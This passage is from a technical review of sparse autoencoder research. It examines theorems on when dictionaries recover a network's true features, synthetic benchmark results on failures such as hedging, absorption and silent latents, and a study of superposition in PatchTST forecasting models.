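In one of their examples, a layer of width two stores three features. The first has a dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second dimension. When their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activations are (0.5, 0.2). An SAE with exactly the right directions returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. It reconstructs the activations perfectly but makes the weakest feature look like the strongest. The errors on the two opposite features are both 0.8 and cancel in the activations, so they don't affect the loss. This is a failure of readability rather than identifiability,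 as with the three equally active features in a plane.

Cui and colleagues prove full recovery when no two feature directions have a positive dot product and features are so sparse that two are almost never active together. In that limit, the true directions minimize the loss. For 99% of the inputs with any active feature to have only one, k must be about 0.02, compared with 50 or 100 in the earlier examples.

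The condition on dot products also limits the theorem to at most two features per dimension, because a space of m dimensions can contain at most 2m directions with no positive dot product between any two. The theorem therefore does not apply to Cui and colleagues' own synthetic test, which had 200 features in 20 dimensions, although each of their SAE's latents did respond to fewer features as the data became sparser.

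They also state that the solution is unique if the SAE has exactly n latents. This is true only if the number of latents that can be active is also limited. Suppose four features form two opposite pairs along the axes of a plane. An SAE whose four latents lie along axes rotated by 45 degrees also reconstructs every activation exactly, so both dictionaries have the same loss. Allowing only one active latent per input would rule out the rotated one.

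For less sparse data, Cui and colleagues propose a reweighted loss that gives less weight to errors in activation coordinates shared by many features. They use each coordinate's variance as a proxy for how few features share it. On synthetic data with low sparsity, this improved the estimated feature strengths at a similar reconstruction error. On the language model Pythia-160M, it raised an automated interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points across 12 layers. The higher score is evidence that the latents are easier to describe, but they need not be the network's own features.

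### Optimal dictionaries without assumptions about the features

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy, without assuming that sparse features generated the data. The loss combines reconstruction error with a penalty on total latent activity. The codes can take any non-negative values, so the results don't account for the limits of an SAE's encoder.

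One condition links the angle between the directions of two latents, i and j, to when they fire. It applies when each latent is sometimes off. The relative activation of j on an input is the difference between its activation and its average activation, divided by that average, so it is −1 when j is off. The negative of the cosine similarity between the two directions must lie within the range of j's relative activations while i is off.

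For independent sparse latents, this range is wide, so almost any angle is allowed. But if i is "dog" and j is "golden retriever", j is always off when i is off. The range then contains only −1, so the cosine similarity must be 1 and the two directions must coincide. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both features as separate latents with their natural firing patterns. Splitting "dog" into separate breeds, or absorbing golden retrievers into their own latent, makes the latents mutually exclusive and satisfies the condition.

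Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. He found no violations among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, or about 14 million ordered pairs, on the kind of text used for training. Violations appeared when he applied the SAE to French or German Wikipedia or to computer code, and they became more common when he applied it to layers further from layer 8. The test can therefore detect when a dictionary does not suit the data, but passing it does not confirm that the latents are true features, because absorbed latents also pass.

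Larger dictionaries do not solve the problem under this penalty. If two perpendicular features are both active at strength 1, representing them separately requires a total activity of 2, while a single latent pointing along their sum requires only √2. With enough latents, the optimal dictionary has one latent for each direction from a learned center to a data point. Many latents then represent particular combinations of features.

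### Which conditions can be checked

| Result | Takes as given | Conclusion | Check on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness, Peng and colleagues | Exact sparsity, all combinations of features, distinguishable sparse codes | No equally efficient alternative dictionary | Only through a fitted dictionary, and never completely |
| Identifiability, Chen and colleagues | Few active features, rare co-occurrence, nearly perpendicular directions | One smallest dictionary, with n unknown | Only through a fitted dictionary |
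| Training, Chen and colleagues | Also random directions, similar frequencies and a huge SAE | A modified SAE finds every direction | Mostly not possible |
| Extreme sparsity, Cui and colleagues | Almost never two active features, no positive dot products | The true directions minimize the loss | Only through a fitted dictionary |
| Optimality, Dorrell | A penalty on total activity and a fully optimized dictionary | Relations that the latents must satisfy | Yes, for the fitted latents |

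Raw activations can reveal some cases where the directions can't be recovered, such as the round, normally distributed cloud in the first section. But the conditions for showing that recovery is possible concern the true features, which can't be seen before fitting a dictionary.

Uniqueness theorems are more useful after a dictionary has been fitted than before. If a dictionary reproduced all possible activations exactly and met the conditions of Peng and colleagues' theorem, no other dictionary could be equally efficient, regardless of how the first was found. Real SAEs leave reconstruction errors, so applying the theorem to them would require a version that allows for such errors.

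Co-occurrence is easy to measure on fitted latents, but the result can mislead. If an SAE has absorbed golden retrievers into their own latent, the "dog" and "golden retriever" latents never fire together, so they pass Chen and colleagues' test even though the true features fail it. Frequent co-occurrence among latents is a warning sign, but its absence is weak evidence that the true features pass.

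More access to the network can replace some assumptions. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 result showing that, for a certain class of functions, one can recover more directions than dimensions by choosing the inputs and observing noisy outputs, whereas an SAE is limited to the activations it is given.

### Dictionaries smaller than the feature count

When an SAE has fewer latents than the layer has features, Peng and colleagues argue, it recovers the most prevalent features first. For a dictionary of D latents, add up the firing probabilities of all features rarer than the D-th most common one, and call the total T(D). They prove that the dictionary recovers feature i, in both direction and firing, if

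pᵢ ≥ C × T(D)

where C is a constant that does not depend on D or n. As D grows, T(D) shrinks and rarer features qualify.

A small dictionary benefits little from latents that combine the network's features. A single latent for "tree beside a sidewalk" saves space if the two usually occur together, but a tree on its own would then need a second latent to subtract the sidewalk. If both features are common and sometimes occur apart, separate latents describe the data better.

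The theorem assumes that exactly k features are active on every input, that the dictionary uses the same k, and that its loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. It also assumes that, for any two features, each is absent on at least a minimum share of the inputs where the other is active. A second theorem covers families of one parent and two child features, such as "pet", "cat" and "dog". It guarantees that the dictionary recovers their firing patterns but not their directions, as the identity with λ would suggest.

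The guarantee covers few features. If firing probabilities fall with rank i as i^(−α), with α above 1, it covers on the order of D^(1−1/α) features. For α = 2 and D = 4,096, that is about 64, up to a constant. If α is 1, roughly the rate that Liu and colleagues measured for tokens, a million features and 131,072 latents give a T(D) twice the probability of the most common feature, so the theorem would guarantee nothing even with C = 1. Peng and colleagues found that SAEs recovered far more features in simulations, so the prevalence order may hold well beyond what the theorem guarantees.

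### Testing the prevalence order on two embedding models

The theory makes three predictions that don't require knowing the true features:

1. Many latents of a small SAE have matches in every larger SAE trained on the same data.
2. SAEs trained on different data share the features that are common in both.
3. Sufficiently large SAEs recover both broad features and the specific features nested within them.

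Peng and colleagues tested these on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a text into a single vector of 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions respectively. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts, increasing L0 from 32 for the smallest SAE to 128 for the largest.

**Matches across sizes.** They paired latents one to one and counted a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as a match. A latent was persistent if it had a match in every larger SAE. To separate the effects of size and sparsity, they also retrained three of the smaller SAEs with an L0 of 128:

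| Latents | Gemini | Nemotron | Gemini, L0 of 128 | Nemotron, L0 of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 58.7% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 39.3% | 41.5% |

Chance can't explain these figures, since random directions in thousands of dimensions almost never have a similarity of 0.7. Retraining the Gemini SAEs from different random starts changed the shares by at most two percentage points. Matching latents by the correlation of their activations gave 59.7% and 66.4% for the SAEs with 4,096 latents.

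More prevalent latents were more likely to persist. In SAEs with at least 16,384 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more prevalent than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80–92% of the time. The relationship was weaker in the smallest SAEs, although the theory gives reason to expect it there too.

For the second prediction, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the full data and on four subsets, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of the latents matched across pairs of SAEs, compared with a median of 1% and a maximum of 15% for principal components. This makes it less likely that the latents matched because the datasets have similar overall variation. But principal components with similar variances can rotate freely when the data change slightly, so they are an easy baseline to beat.

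The third test examined nested features using labeled hierarchies: the first one or two letters of words, the continents and countries of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, Peng and colleagues chose the best single latent on half of the data and computed its F1 score on the other half. The average score at every level of the hierarchies was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

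Some broad features disappeared at intermediate dictionary sizes and then returned. In the Gemini model, the best latent for words beginning with "a" detected 96% of the words beginning with "ab" when the dictionary had 512 latents, 24% when it had 2,048, and 95% when it had 131,072.

Peng and colleagues attribute this to the number of latents available to a family of features. With one latent for "pet", "cat" and "dog", the SAE learns a mixture that fires for every pet. With two, it learns "pet and cat" and "pet and dog", so no latent fires for all pets. With three, it can learn each feature separately.

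However, the dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs had the same L0 as the largest. Most of the splitting may have come from too strict a limit on active latents rather than too small a dictionary. This is a reason to doubt that larger dictionaries will restore broad features unless L0 also rises. The limit may also explain the apparent conflict with Dorrell. Dorrell's penalty is always lower for a code with less total activity, whereas a fixed L0 gives no advantage to using fewer latents than allowed.

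The first two tests measure agreement between SAEs, which could share the same mistakes. If two SAEs both absorb golden retrievers into a separate latent, their latents match each other without matching the network's features. The labeled hierarchies come closer to testing recovery, but they cover only 834 categories chosen by people. Between the two models' SAEs, which had 131,072 latents each, about 11,000 pairs of latents (8%) had activations that correlated at 0.7 or higher. Both models produce one vector per text, and Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the predictions on the internal layers of a model that generates text.

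## Testing trained dictionaries on data with known features

When researchers generate the activations themselves, they can score recovery against the true features instead of relying on agreement between SAEs. They can also replace only the dictionary or only the encoder to see which one fails.

### Replacing the dictionary and the encoder separately

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, generated activations by summing random feature directions. Each input had k = 10 active features with strengths between 0 and 1, and the feature count n ranged from 50 to 10,000. With 100 features, the width m was 47, about twice k ln(n/k). The widths of the larger models are less clear, because they state both that m/n stayed fixed as n grew and that superposition intensified.

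Each method's score was the average correlation between latent activations and true feature strengths, with latents and features paired one to one. The methods were also tested on combinations of features that did not appear in training. One chosen feature appeared only with features from one half of the list during training, and only with features from the other half during the test.

Per-input optimization with the true dictionary worked at every size, with a correlation of at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and 0.83 on unfamiliar ones, so the activations contained enough information to read the features. Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between optimizing the codes and optimizing the directions, reached a correlation of about 0.98 with 100 features but only 0.3 with 10,000. The paper gives the limit of classical dictionary learning's success as 500 features in one place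 and 1,000 in another.

SAEs mostly scored between 0.15 and 0.4. Replacing their encoders with per-input optimization made little difference, which suggests that the dictionary was the problem. With 5,000 features, the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions was only about 0.2 to 0.35 for both SAEs and classical dictionary learning. A TopK SAE activated the correct number of latents, but only 3% of them matched features that were present.

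In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' results with 100 features, most of the TopK SAE's error came from the encoder, although they conclude that learning the dictionary is the bottleneck. The SAE's directions had an average similarity of 0.93 to the true ones, yet only about half of its active latents were correct. Per-input optimization with the same dictionary gave a correlation of 0.87 even on unfamiliar combinations of features, while the SAE's own codes reached only 0.35 to 0.45 in an experiment on training data.

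The failures with thousands of features may also reflect a shortage of data. Every model in the size comparison trained on 5,000 inputs. Each feature was active on about 500 inputs when there were 100 features, but on only about 10 when there were 5,000. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave classical dictionary learning just 100 inputs for 100 features, each feature was again active on about 10 inputs, and the correlation was only about 0.5. They varied the amount of data only with 100 features. At that size, increasing the data to as many as 100,000 inputs improved TopK and ReLU SAEs only slightly, and JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate firing threshold for each latent, got worse.

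### Near-perfect reconstruction with the wrong directions

In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) reports an even clearer failure. The data had 256 features, each a random direction in 64 dimensions. Each feature fired on one input in 32, so k was 8, and its strength when active was between 1 and 2. In some settings, Plascencia paired features so that a "child" fired only when its "parent" did.

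The experiment follows a plan that the mathematician Lionel Levine published as an open problem. The plan has 165 settings, which combine eleven degrees of nesting, five sparsity penalties and three dictionary sizes, with 20 random starts for each setting. Plascencia ran ten of the settings exactly as planned, training 200 ReLU SAEs. Full recovery required every feature to have its own latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 between the two.

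None of the 200 SAEs achieved this, although all reconstructed the activations almost perfectly. The median similarity between a feature and its closest latent was between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting. The SAEs would still have failed with a similarity threshold of 0.90, at which they recovered an average of at most 34 of the 256 features in any setting.

Plascencia then doubled the training time in the best setting with 256 latents, which raised the median similarity only from 0.727 to 0.729. Training on small batches, the usual method, gave 0.739 and was about 64 times faster, so Plascencia used it to run all 165 settings, training another 3,300 SAEs. None recovered all the features, though a third had only 128 latents, too few to do so. The best setting matched 4.6% of the features on average.

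The SAEs' codes were far too dense. In the ten original settings, between 75 and 123 latents were active on a typical input, compared with 4 to 8 true features. That is more active latents than the layer has dimensions, and a code that dense can reconstruct activations with almost any set of directions. (The count includes very weak activations, so it may overstate how many latents mattered.)

Plascencia leaves the cause open, but a rough calculation suggests that the penalties were too weak for this type of encoder. At the strongest penalty, λ = 0.01, a perfect code without nesting has a total activity of 8 × 1.5 = 12, which adds 0.12 to the loss. An SAE with one latent pointing each way along all 64 axes also reconstructs perfectly, but its total activity of about 27 adds 0.27. Using the true features therefore lowers the loss by at most 0.15. Reconstructing nothing would give a loss of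 about 9, so an encoder that leaves even 2% of the variance unexplained loses this advantage.

A one-step encoder is unlikely to be that accurate here, because with eight active features in 64 dimensions, interference has a standard deviation of about 0.54, while the strengths lie between 1 and 2. Weaker penalties shrink the advantage further. A stronger penalty might help, but the similarity had already begun to fall as λ rose from 0.003 to 0.01.

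### Too few active latents: hedging

When an SAE allows too few active latents to represent a feature separately, it can reduce its error by adding part of that feature to the latents of correlated features. This is called hedging, and it also occurs when the dictionary has too few latents.

Suppose feature 2 is present on half of the inputs with feature 1 and never appears without it. Their directions w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular, their strengths are 1, and the SAE has only one latent. If the latent outputs w₁, the squared error is 0 when feature 1 is alone and 1 when both are present, or ½ on average. If it outputs w₁ + ½w₂, the error is ¼ in both cases. The mixed direction halves the average error, even though it matches neither feature.

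Negative correlations also cause mixing. If feature 2 never appears with feature 1 but appears on half of the inputs that lack feature 1, the decoder's offset can include ½w₂ as an estimate of feature 2's contribution. The latent for feature 1 then has to subtract ½w₂, so it points along w₁ − ½w₂.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found both patterns in trained SAEs. They placed five features on perpendicular axes in 20 dimensions and correlated one of them with the other four. Each feature was active 40% of the time, so an average of two were active at once (k = 2). A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. They then started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features moved away from the correct directions and picked up a component of the feature correlated with them, with the same sign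 as the correlation.

A repeat of the test used 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions and a k of 11. The SAE learned every feature when its L0 was 11. At an L0 of 5, all its latents were mixed, but at 18 many were still correct. This suggests that setting L0 too low is worse than setting it somewhat too high.

This mixing lowers the reconstruction error. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true directions had an error of 4.88, so choosing between them by reconstruction at equal sparsity would favor the wrong one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is below k, the true dictionary is not a local minimum of the error.

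The direction in which L0 changes during training also affects what an SAE learns. SAEs that started at an L0 of 20 and decreased to 11 still learned the correct features, but those that started at 2 and increased to 11 kept many mixed latents.

Mixed latents tend to resemble each other, so comparing latents can help find the right L0 without knowing the features. In the model with 50 features, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents was lowest at the true k of 11. JumpReLU SAEs also settled near this L0 over a wide range of sparsity penalties. These results could help estimate k, the most influential input to the critical width. However, the features in these tests were orthogonal, so the SAEs did not have to undo any superposition.

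### Absorption and splitting

The reconstruction error causes hedging, and the sparsity penalty causes absorption. Suppose 10% of inputs contain a golden retriever and another 10% contain some other dog. The features "dog" and "golden retriever" have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1. If each feature has its own latent, other dogs activate one latent and golden retrievers activate both, so the average total activity is 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.3.

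If a single latent of length one represents golden retrievers instead, the average falls to 0.1 + 0.1 × √2, or about 0.24, and the reconstruction is still perfect.

Shi and colleagues describe a derivation by Chanin and others in which the correct solution gradually changes into the absorbed one. The reconstruction stays perfect throughout while the penalty falls steadily, so training can move from the correct solution to the wrong one by lowering the loss. The derivation does not fix the directions' lengths, but the penalty also falls at every step if they are fixed at one. The two features in the derivation are perpendicular, so absorption does not require superposition.

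Splitting means that several latents together represent one feature. Shi and colleagues report an example by Makelov and others with two features that never occur together. Each activation is one of two fixed points in 100 dimensions plus random noise. For penalties up to about 7, a partly random dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two latents, because the extra latents represent the noise. The comparison assumes unlimited data, so more training inputs would not remove the advantage of splitting.

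Plascencia's results show that these incentives do not always determine what training produces. No latent merged a pair of features, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair. The SAEs were probably too far from the true directions for recognizable absorption to occur. Among the original settings, splitting occurred only in the one with 512 latents, in 5 of 20 runs.

### Correct directions that never fire

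Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested whether latents with the right directions also respond to their features. Bal trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues with 32 features, eight dimensions and a firing probability of 0.05. The model kept the 22 most important features. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on the model's activations and counted a kept feature as recovered if some latent had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the feature's direction.

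| SAE | L0 | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| TopK | 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| TopK | 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| TopK | 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| ReLU with a penalty | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| ReLU with a penalty | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |

On average, about one of the 22 features is active at a time. As L0 rose further above this number, reconstruction improved but recovery fell. Recovery was again lowest when more latents were active than the layer had dimensions.

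Next, Bal presented each feature on its own, switched off the matched latent and measured the effect on the toy model's output. In the TopK SAE with an L0 of 4, two of the 22 matched latents had no effect because they never fired for their feature, despite similarities above 0.999. With an L0 of 13, this happened for 17 of the 22. The paper's abstract describes these 17 as 77% of the features that passed the recovery bar, but the 77% is a share of all 22 matched pairs, most of which were poor matches. Only one of the 17 had a similarity above 0.90.

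Bal later repeated the audit with a training procedure that gives the same result every time. The SAE with an L0 of 4 again had two silent latents among 22 recovered features. The SAE with an L0 of 13 now recovered 18 of 22 features, and three of the latents for those features were silent. Bal attributes the change to small numerical differences in training. But the rise in recovery from 11% to 82% is large enough to weaken the evidence that an L0 of 13 prevents recovery in this model.

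Silent latents appeared in the repeated audit because the toy model had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions, and one latent was the best match for both features in a pair. The ReLU let that latent fire for only one of them. If the matching had taken the sign into account, the other feature would not have counted as recovered by that latent.

However, forcing such a latent on and reversing its sign raised the output for the second feature, with little effect on others. The latent's direction can therefore be useful for changing a network's behavior even if the latent can't be used to detect the feature.

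### Under-training that looks like superposition

The network that produces the activations can also be trained for too few steps. Bal trained toy models with 20 features and 20 dimensions, so every feature could have its own dimension. After 1,500 training steps, the model appeared to superpose about 8% of the features at a firing probability of 0.05, and 82% at 0.01. After 8,000 steps, it superposed none, and the loss was close to zero.

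Rare features appear in few training batches, so their directions take longer to separate. If training stops too early, sparser features overlap more. The theory of superposition predicts the same pattern, so undertraining can be mistaken for superposition. Training for longer can reveal the error, as can a control model with as many dimensions as features.

Bal also found the opposite error. With 160 features in 20 dimensions and a firing probability of 0.01, each feature's share of a dimension was about 0.08, below the cut-off of 0.1 for possibly dropped features. But the features' direction vectors were all longer than one, so the model had stored every feature and spread them evenly. Dividing 20 dimensions equally among 160 features gives each only 0.125, so a fixed cut-off can misclassify features in very crowded layers.

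### A larger benchmark with several difficulties at once

SynthSAEBench, the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso from the first section, combines many of these difficulties. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with a k of 34. The most common features fire on up to 40% of inputs and the rarest on about one in 2,000. About two thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a child can fire only when its parent does and never at the same time as a sibling. Features also have weak correlations beyond those the trees create.

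*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* tested 35 SAEs on this data, covering five designs at seven values of L0 from 15 to 45. Each SAE had the recommended 4,096 latents and trained on 200 million inputs. According to Shi and colleagues, the average similarity between matched latents and features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A perfect SAE of this size would score 1, so no design came close. A standard test of whether single latents can identify a concept gave accuracies above 0.99 throughout this range, so it could not be used to separate better dictionaries from worse ones.

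Korznikov and colleagues ran four designs on the same benchmark:

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Average best similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 20 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| TopK | 100 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK | 20 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| BatchTopK | 100 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| JumpReLU | 20 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| JumpReLU | 100 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka | 20 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Matryoshka | 100 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

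Every design did better with an L0 of 100, three times the true k, than with an L0 of 20. This agrees with the finding that setting L0 too low does more harm than setting it too high, at least while L0 stays well below the width.

The ranking of designs is harder to explain, because Matryoshka SAEs did worst here but had the best latents in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests on the same data. The two studies used different training settings and similarity scores, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not include TopK. A ranking from either study may therefore not hold under another training setup, even on the same data.

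### Telling the causes of failure apart

A dictionary can fail to recover features because of the objective, the optimization or the encoder. When the features are known, a few comparisons can usually identify the cause.

If the objective is at fault, the true dictionary has a higher loss than the learned one. One can test for this by computing both losses, as in the comparison of 2.73 with 4.88, or by starting training at the true dictionary and checking whether training moves away from it. Longer training and more data do not fix this kind of failure, which includes absorption, splitting and hedging.

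If optimization is at fault, the true dictionary has a lower loss than the learned one, but training does not reach it. The result then depends on the starting point or the training schedule. For example, the SAEs that began with an L0 of 2 kept their mixed latents after L0 rose to 11. Bal's toy models are another example, though there the network was under-trained rather than an SAE.

If the encoder is the problem, the dictionary's directions are right but the codes are wrong, and optimizing the codes for each input with the same dictionary improves them. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' TopK SAE with 100 features fits this description.

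The causes can also combine. An encoder that can't compute accurate codes for the true dictionary raises that dictionary's loss, so training favors other directions. Swapping in a better encoder afterwards does not help, because the dictionary is already wrong. The rough calculation for Plascencia's SAEs points to this combination. One could test this by fixing the decoder at the true directions, training only the encoder, and comparing the loss with that of the learned SAEs.

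### Why some studies report recovery and others none

The ratio of m to k ln(n/k) measures how much room a layer has for its features. If it were enough to predict recovery, SAEs should do better where it is higher:

| Study | n | m | k | m ÷ k ln(n/k) | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 1.0 | TopK | 99.9% of features above 0.8 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 1.0 | BatchTopK | 0.1% above 0.8 |
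| Barin-Pacela and colleagues | 100 | 47 | 10 | 2.0 | TopK | Average similarity 0.93 |
| Plascencia | 256 | 64 | 8 | 2.3 | ReLU with a penalty | At most 4.6% above 0.95 |
| Bal | 22 | 8 | 1.1 | 2.4 | TopK, L0 of 4 | 100% above 0.90 |
| *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 3.7 | Five designs | Average similarity 0.56–0.79 |

The ratio does not separate the successes from the failures. The most crowded layer has both the best and the worst result on a large feature set, and the SAE design accounts for the difference. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that per-input optimization with the true dictionary began to work at a ratio of about 2. All but one of the layers in the table reach that ratio, so crowding is unlikely to explain why Plascencia's SAEs failed.

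**Tuning** probably explains more. The clear successes in the table all come from TopK SAEs with an L0 well below the width. Plascencia used a weak penalty, which left more latents active than the layer has dimensions. In Bal's experiments, ReLU SAEs with weak penalties also recovered few features, and a stronger penalty raised recovery from 15% to 77%. Relative to feature strength, that penalty was about 15 times the largest one Plascencia tried.

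**Unequal frequencies** also affect recovery. Korznikov and colleagues' TopK SAE recovered nearly all features when every feature fired equally often. With a few common features and many rare ones, recovery ranged from 7% to 43% across the designs they tested. For BatchTopK and JumpReLU, almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent, consistent with Peng and colleagues' prediction that features are recovered in order of prevalence.

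**Correlation** between features did little harm in *Sparse but Wrong* as long as L0 was correct, but those features were orthogonal. The effect of **nesting** is less certain. In Plascencia's experiments, the best settings matched 4.6% of the features with no nesting and 4.5% with full nesting. But we can't tell from this how much harm nesting does, because the SAEs failed even without it, and nested child features were also 32 times rarer than the others.

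The effect of **size** is hard to separate from the effect of the amount of data. SynthSAEBench has the most features of any dataset in the table, but its SAEs, trained on 200 million inputs, reached similarities of up to 0.79. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' SAEs did much worse with 5,000 features and 5,000 inputs.

Training TopK SAEs with an L0 of 8 on Plascencia's data would directly test the role of tuning. It would also be quick, since training 20 SAEs in small batches took less than ten minutes. Plascencia lists other SAE designs among the next steps.

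## Comparing the prediction with reports from time-series and scientific models

Researchers must infer superposition from indirect signs in networks trained on real data. Most reports on such networks conclude that they superpose features. A 2026 study of forecasting models reached the opposite conclusion, so it is a useful test of whether the usual signs can distinguish networks that superpose features from those that don't.

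### A forecaster with no apparent superposition

PatchTST is a transformer that forecasts a series of measurements by splitting past measurements into short overlapping segments and treating them much as a language model treats tokens. On the standard benchmarks, DLinear, a far simpler model with a single linear layer, often forecasts just as well. In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) proposed that this is because the benchmarks don't require the rich set of features that transformers can store in superposition.

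Yıldırım trained 32 one-layer versions of PatchTST, one for each combination of eight benchmarks and four forecast lengths. The benchmarks cover weather, electricity use, road traffic, exchange rates and four records from electrical transformers (the ETT datasets). Each model took 336 time steps as input and forecast the next 96, 192, 336 or 720. The feed-forward layer had 32 neurons for exchange rates and the ETT datasets, 128 for weather, 192 for traffic and 256 for electricity. Yıldırım then trained ReLU SAEs on the neurons' activations, with dictionaries 0.5, 1 and 4 times the layer's width, and looked for three signs of superposition.

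If the layer held many overlapping features, a larger dictionary should separate more of them and preserve the forecasts better. Yıldırım replaced the activations with SAE reconstructions and measured how much the forecast error rose. The rise differed by an average of only 0.214 percentage points between the largest and smallest dictionaries.

If a layer has many hidden features, most latents in a large dictionary should fire. In three of the four Traffic models, 55–66% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never fired.

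When Yıldırım multiplied the ten most active latents by five, the forecasts changed by an average of 0.031, on a scale where each series has a standard deviation of about one.

Yıldırım concludes that the layer shows no evidence of strong superposition, and that competitive forecasting doesn't need it.

### What the forecast error can detect

In 23 of the 32 models, even the half-size dictionary changed the forecast error by less than 1%, so the comparison of dictionary sizes had little room to show a difference. The larger dictionaries lowered the error in reconstructing the activations by between 5% and 48%, but the forecasts barely changed. Traffic alone accounts for nearly half of the 0.214 points.

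The forecasts may not depend much on this layer. In an appendix, Yıldırım set all of the layer's activations to zero, which raised the forecast error by as much as 131% on Electricity but lowered it by 6.6% in one exchange-rate model. The median increase in the published table is 5.8%, though the text gives 6.8%. For the 16 ETT models it is under 2%. If removing the whole layer barely affects the error, a poor reconstruction will also barely affect it, whether or not the layer superposes features. Larger forecasters may have the same problem, since *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models* reports redundant components in the intermediate layers of several leading models.

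The SAEs' sparsity makes this insensitivity easier to see. In the Traffic model that forecasts 336 steps ahead, the half-size SAE had an average of 0.3 active latents per activation (L0), so at least 70% of the activations had no active latent. The SAE replaced each of these activations with the same fixed output, yet the forecast error rose by only 3%, compared with 12% when the whole layer was set to zero. We therefore can't use forecast error to determine how many features the code should contain.

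The results on Electricity are better evidence for Yıldırım's view, because the forecasts there depend on the layer. Zeroing the layer raised the error by 25–131%, while the half-size SAE, with 128 latents, raised it by only 2–3%. A small dictionary therefore preserved most of what the forecasts needed from the layer. But the comparison with zeroing may make the SAE look better than it is, since the neurons' average activations may not be zero. Replacing each activation with its average would be a fairer baseline.

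The dead latents don't support the conclusion either. Yıldırım describes the larger dictionaries as "largely inactive", but 29 of the 32 had at most 7% dead latents. On the ETT datasets, this means at least 119 live latents for 32 neurons. Even the Traffic dictionary with the most dead latents had about 263 live ones for 192 neurons. Sarkar and Deka counted each live latent in Pythia-410M as a feature, and by that standard all 32 layers would be in superposition. But the counts are weak evidence in both directions, because that standard is unreliable and a latent counted as live here if its activation exceeded 0.00001 even once in the test set.

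Amplifying latents doesn't test for superposition. The response could be strong in a layer with a few perpendicular features and weak in one with thousands of overlapping features, where each feature contributes little. The effects also weren't always small, since the shifts on Electricity were 19–23% of the model's average forecast error, compared with 4–8% on the ETT datasets. A control that moved the activations equally far in a random direction would show whether the latents' directions affect forecasts more than random ones do.

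Yıldırım also trained 256 SAEs with λ from 0.1 to 0.0001 to check that the penalty had not suppressed real features, but reports only their L0. For one ETT dataset, the average L0 of the largest dictionary rose from zero to 69.5 as λ fell, more than twice the number of neurons. L0 alone doesn't show whether larger dictionaries would help at another λ.

The study lacks a positive control, a forecaster known to use superposition. One could train the same small model on artificial series containing several hundred rare patterns, each followed by a different continuation. If the model learned them all and dictionary size still made almost no difference to the forecasts, the test could not detect superposition.

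### How many features fit into 32 neurons

Yıldırım also argues that a task such a narrow network can solve must have very low intrinsic dimensionality, and that a network with fewer features than dimensions is under no pressure to superpose them.

The toy model shows why the first step isn't safe. Setting the critical width k ln(n/k) equal to 32, with four active features, gives

n = 4 × e^(32/4) ≈ 12,000

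An L0 of about four is typical of the half-size dictionaries on the ETT datasets, though L0 is a poor guide to k. The feature count is also extremely sensitive to the formula's unknown constant, because it appears in the exponent:

| Constant | k | Features that fit into 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12,000 |
| 1.3 | 4 | 1,900 |
| 2 | 4 | 220 |
| 1 | 8 | 440 |

The formula was derived for much larger layers, so none of these numbers is a real estimate. But all are well above 32, so the width alone doesn't rule out superposition.

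A shortage of useful features could rule out superposition. The success of linear forecasters suggests that there may be such a shortage, because a linear model uses only weighted sums of past values. Yıldırım cites FITS, which uses a single linear layer on frequencies and 10,000 to 50,000 parameters to match PatchTST on standard benchmarks. The useful features may also be dense, since a series has a level, a slope and a position in its daily cycle at every moment. The toy model gives dense features their own dimensions, and small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks seem to do the same.

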